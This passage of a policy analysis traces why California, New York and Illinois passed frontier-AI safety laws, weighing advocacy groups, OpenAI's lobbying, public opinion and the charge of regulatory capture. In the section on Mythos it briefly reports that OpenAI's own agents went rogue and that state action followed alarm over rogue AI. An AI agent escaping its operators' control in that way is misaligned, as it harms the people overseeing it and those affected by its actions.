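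The industry's opposition is better evidence of the advocates' influence, because trade groups were unlikely to fight laws that the industry wanted for itself. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, July 2025) lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California State Assembly analysis still listed both in September, after lawmakers had narrowed the bill in 13 ways to satisfy critics, though it warned that some positions might be out of date. The Computer & Communications Industry Association says in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that it joined a coalition letter against the California bill and asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act.

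The company explanation fits SB 1047 even less well. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. No large developer had asked for anything like it, and no accident had forced legislators to address the subject. The idea that a state should regulate catastrophic AI risk came from Senator Wiener and the groups around him.

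They obtained much less in SB 53. Revanur told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that the law's immediate effect was not "the real win," since many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily. In Revanur's view, the gain was that large states were building the capacity to act quickly if the federal government did not. The Secure AI Project made its unmet goals clear when it endorsed Tom Steyer, who lost the race for governor. In a statement from Steyer's campaign, Beckstead praised Steyer's commitment to mandatory safety testing before release and to minimum safety standards, neither of which is in SB 53.

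### Shared people and shared ideas

Some of the same people worked on several of these rules. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, then chaired the EU working group on technical risk mitigation. He also led the international report that California's committee quoted when considering SB 53. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California report on frontier policy and was vice-chair of the EU group on transparency. CSIS says that many of the same civil society organizations were active in Brussels and in the American states, sometimes with the same philanthropic funders. It also says that state lawmakers coordinated with each other.

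CSIS doubts that this overlap arose because Europe exported its rules. It argues that laws and company practice coevolved between autumn 2023 and 2025, as companies, academics, officials and advocates developed them side by side. For example, the idea of a safety framework passed from METR to Anthropic, and then to the Seoul commitments, the EU Code and SB 53. The leading companies already had frameworks to publish by the time a legislature required them.

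Even if SB 53 only wrote existing company practice into law, it can still carry out the AI safety community's idea. Wiener's own press release, on the California State Senate website, said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to put all companies on a level playing field, which could suggest that companies got the rules they preferred. But the practice came from a safety nonprofit, and the first company to adopt it was the one with the closest ties to the AI safety community.

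However, companies had chosen which of the community's ideas to adopt, and they accepted written plans more readily than outside control. SB 1047 would have required the ability to shut a model down, but none of the later California, Illinois, Michigan or New York bills that CSIS examined include that requirement. Shared personnel are also stronger evidence of access than of influence, because the companies had access too, and Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views on nearly all of these rules.

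### What the companies asked for

Anthropic published a proposal for transparency legislation while California and New York were still debating theirs. The proposal would cover only the largest developers and would mainly require them to disclose information. CSIS counted it among the two lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and was surprised that it lacked security measures. Anthropic later supported SB 53, and is the only frontier developer named as a supporter in the September analysis. Its support is hard to attribute to one motive, because the company has commercial reasons to prefer light rules and many of its staff belong to the AI safety community.

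OpenAI's position changed more. It lobbied against SB 1047, as did Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government override state AI laws and offer developers a voluntary framework without rules of its own. That August, OpenAI made a narrower request. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote to Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asking California to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

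Under that plan, signing the EU Code would have counted as compliance with California law, whatever the company did afterwards. SB 53 did not adopt the plan. The act lets the Office of Emergency Services recognize certain federal laws, regulations and guidance documents, but not the EU Code.

OpenAI had more success with other parts of the text. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, published in May 2026, describes the California and New York laws as largely reflecting the company's preferred policies. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken both California bills and had pressed Hochul to bring the RAISE Act into line with SB 53. Calvin is an opponent whom OpenAI had subpoenaed for documents about SB 53, but Lehane agreed that the company had been particularly successful with the two governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any single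 group had engineered the governor's decisions.

The September analysis partly supports Calvin. It attributes the cuts to "opposition concerns." They included removing audits that would have started in 2030, lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The analysis does not identify which opponent won which cut, so how much OpenAI contributed remains uncertain.

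By then Lehane was promoting "reverse federalism," a plan to build a national standard out of matching state laws. The model was data privacy, where technology lobbyists had obtained similar laws in many states. Privacy advocates considered those laws giveaways. Lehane told Politico that regulation was never in doubt in states as Democratic as California and New York, and that the question "was what kind."

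Lehane's remark is strong evidence about what caused the laws, because a lobbyist has every reason to claim more credit. By his account, OpenAI shaped the laws but did not create the demand for them. But he attributed that demand to the states' politics and did not credit the AI safety community.

Illinois's rules are harder to explain as the work of AI companies. In April 2026, OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm. A rival bill would have made developers liable, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI-backed bill was unlikely to pass. A month later, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which includes annual audits. Calvin had expected the company to ask for the California text, without audits, and called the endorsement a pleasant surprise.

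### Is SB 53 a floor or a ceiling?

Once SB 53 was law, its final text became a benchmark for other states. CSIS suggests that this produced a "lock-in effect." New York's bill and a pending one in Massachusetts both moved quickly toward California's combination of disclosure duties and a $500 million revenue threshold. Legislators who wanted further requirements had to explain why their state needed them when California had not adopted them, and companies could object to a patchwork of laws without opposing safety.

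Later states can treat such a benchmark as a ceiling and stop where California stopped, or as a floor and add to it. New York's final text, which dropped the ban on risky deployment, is the best evidence for a ceiling. OpenAI also seemed to want a ceiling in its July essay, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). The essay named safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the essential elements, and warned of "policy creep" if states added much else. Lehane also wrote that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

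But the July list already included audits, which California had dropped ten months earlier. By September, eight weeks after defending a ceiling, OpenAI was describing something closer to a floor. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place," and the company now supported independent audits in Massachusetts as well.

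Revanur thinks each state law makes the next one easier, because governments are more comfortable following a precedent. Illinois fits this argument, since its legislators adopted California's text and could spend their effort on the audit. MultiState found the definitions nearly identical in all three states, so a weakness in California's wording tends to spread to the others. So far, states have added new duties to California's and left the existing ones mostly unchanged. Bills such as California's AB 1, which would broaden the definition of an incident, could change that.

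### Before and after Mythos

Timing helps distinguish the third explanation from the others. The events that matter most are the announcement of Mythos in April 2026 and the news of the Hugging Face attack that July.

| Measure | Date | After Mythos? | After news of the Hugging Face attack? | New duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code published | July 2025 | No | No | Yes, for signatories, backed by the AI Act |
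| SB 53 signed | September 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act, final text signed | March 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 passed by the legislature | May 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trump's order on access to models | June 2026 | Yes | No | No, voluntary |
| California's two auditing laws signed | September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, they regulate auditors |
| Newsom's order on AI safety | September 2026 | Yes | Yes | None directly; it instructs state agencies |

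Three of the four measures that created duties for developers came before Mythos. Fear of a particular model or accident cannot explain them, though general alarm after ChatGPT may have helped. The Hugging Face attack cannot explain the Illinois measure either, because the legislature had finished its work on it in May, before the attack.

The jump in capability that came with Mythos could explain the outcome in Illinois. MultiState wrote that the AI safety community had seemed ready to take a year off from big political battles until the late push there, and that OpenAI's change of position helped. This does not look like a long-planned advocacy campaign, but advocates had been demanding the audit since SB 1047, and Representative Didech had proposed one in Illinois in 2025. Mythos may have changed how legislators and companies felt about an existing idea.

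Events clearly affected OpenAI by September. Lehane wrote that, because of "the recent jump in capabilities," the company was supporting some California bills it had previously declined to endorse. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connected OpenAI's call for binding federal rules to the company's own agents going rogue. But Xinhua's dates show that OpenAI announced its support for the two auditing bills after the legislature had passed them, on the day Newsom signed them. The announcement is good evidence of the company's views at that point, but it does little to show that OpenAI caused the laws.

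Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety plans. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order responded to alarm over rogue AI and revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed in 2024. The accidents had made action more urgent, and some of the rules were already written. Jess Whittlestone had recommended this approach when governments were losing interest, advising advocates to have rules ready for when demand returned. Alarm produced less in Washington, where the government was less willing to act. Mythos led to a draft order on mandatory testing, but the testing became voluntary after companies objected.

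### What the public wanted

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who said they were more concerned than excited was 52 percent in 2023, 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. Public opinion therefore hardly changed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53, while the bill changed far more.

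Gallup asked a more relevant question in spring 2025. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Because the question combined safety with data security, some of the 80 percent may have been thinking mainly of data security. Both surveys also predate Mythos, and neither measured how much people cared. Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that voters approved of safety rules but ranked other issues higher.

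The laws that states passed suggest the same order of priorities. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden 2026), a study for the Institute for Family Studies, examined 276 state laws on AI from 2023 to 2025. It counted 82 laws on deepfakes, in 38 states, but only 33 laws that placed specific duties on AI developers or the businesses that use their systems. Laws on frontier models were a small part of those 33. Hayden interprets the 276 laws as a consensus among the American people, which goes too far, since legislatures also respond to lobbyists and to each other. Still, if public opinion had been the main cause, rules on catastrophic risk would probably have come after rules on chatbots and fake videos.

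Public opinion explains more about why the laws survived. Revanur credits a coalition of conservative family groups, mothers who had lost children to AI companions, actors, singers and safety researchers with holding off federal preemption. Most of them were not defending SB 53 in particular, but a broad federal override would have removed it along with the laws they cared about. Revanur believes the groups would not all have found each other without active coordination. Revanur's own group, Encode, took part in that coordination, so the claim is self-interested, but the industry side had the money and still could not agree on an offer.

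By autumn 2026 public opinion had also influenced Newsom. Gizmodo (2026) described him as a longtime friend of Silicon Valley now governing a public that had soured on AI, and cited data centers and children's deaths by suicide after conversations with chatbots. These grievances made strict AI rules safer for politicians to support, but they do not explain why some of the rules concern biological weapons or loss of control.

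### The charge of capture

Much of this also fits a critical account in which the largest companies captured the agenda. On this view, OpenAI accepted regulation once it was inevitable, kept penalties and liability low, and then promoted the result as a national standard. The New Republic notes that Fei-Fei Li, one of the leaders of Newsom's working group, also runs a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which had lobbied against SB 1047. Stricter rules might even help the leading companies. When OpenAI asked California in August to require monitoring during development and stronger cybersecurity, Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned of a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Kimura also said the new safeguards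 might be necessary.

The argument that these laws protect leading AI companies from competition is weak as the laws stand. Their main duties apply only above the $500 million revenue threshold, which California's lawmakers had raised to satisfy opponents. Google and Meta can afford an audit as easily as OpenAI can, and start-ups below the threshold don't need one. The argument would become much stronger if a legislature imposed the same monitoring costs on small developers. OpenAI has said that frontier rules should not apply to small developers.

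A better reply to the charge of capture is that companies have accepted duties they once fought, which they would not have needed to do if they controlled the agenda. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, which included annual audits, and CCIA argued in 2025 that mandatory audits would create costs without increasing safety. A year later OpenAI was supporting mandatory audits in two states. By then it had also failed to get state laws overridden, or to have its signature on the EU code accepted in place of compliance with them.

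The September 2026 essay described OpenAI as having "supported" SB 53, although, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Companies can easily claim a law as their own once it places little burden on them. A bill such as AB 1, which would put state-assigned evaluators inside OpenAI's offices, will be a harder test of its support.

SB 53 passes the cause test because nobody outside the AI safety community was pressing for a law on loss of control, though California would probably have passed other AI laws in 2025 without the community. The RAISE Act passes for the same reason, though Hochul and the industry are mostly responsible for its final wording. The EU Code is a closer case. The AI Act called for a code anyway, but Bengio and the other drafters shaped the safety chapter, above all by making outside testing the default, which Article 55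 doesn't mention. In Illinois, advocates supplied the idea of an audit, but the law might well have failed without OpenAI's support, and OpenAI might not have given it if models had improved more slowly. The Trump administration's testing agreements do not pass, because officials wanted them for national security and would probably have sought them anyway.
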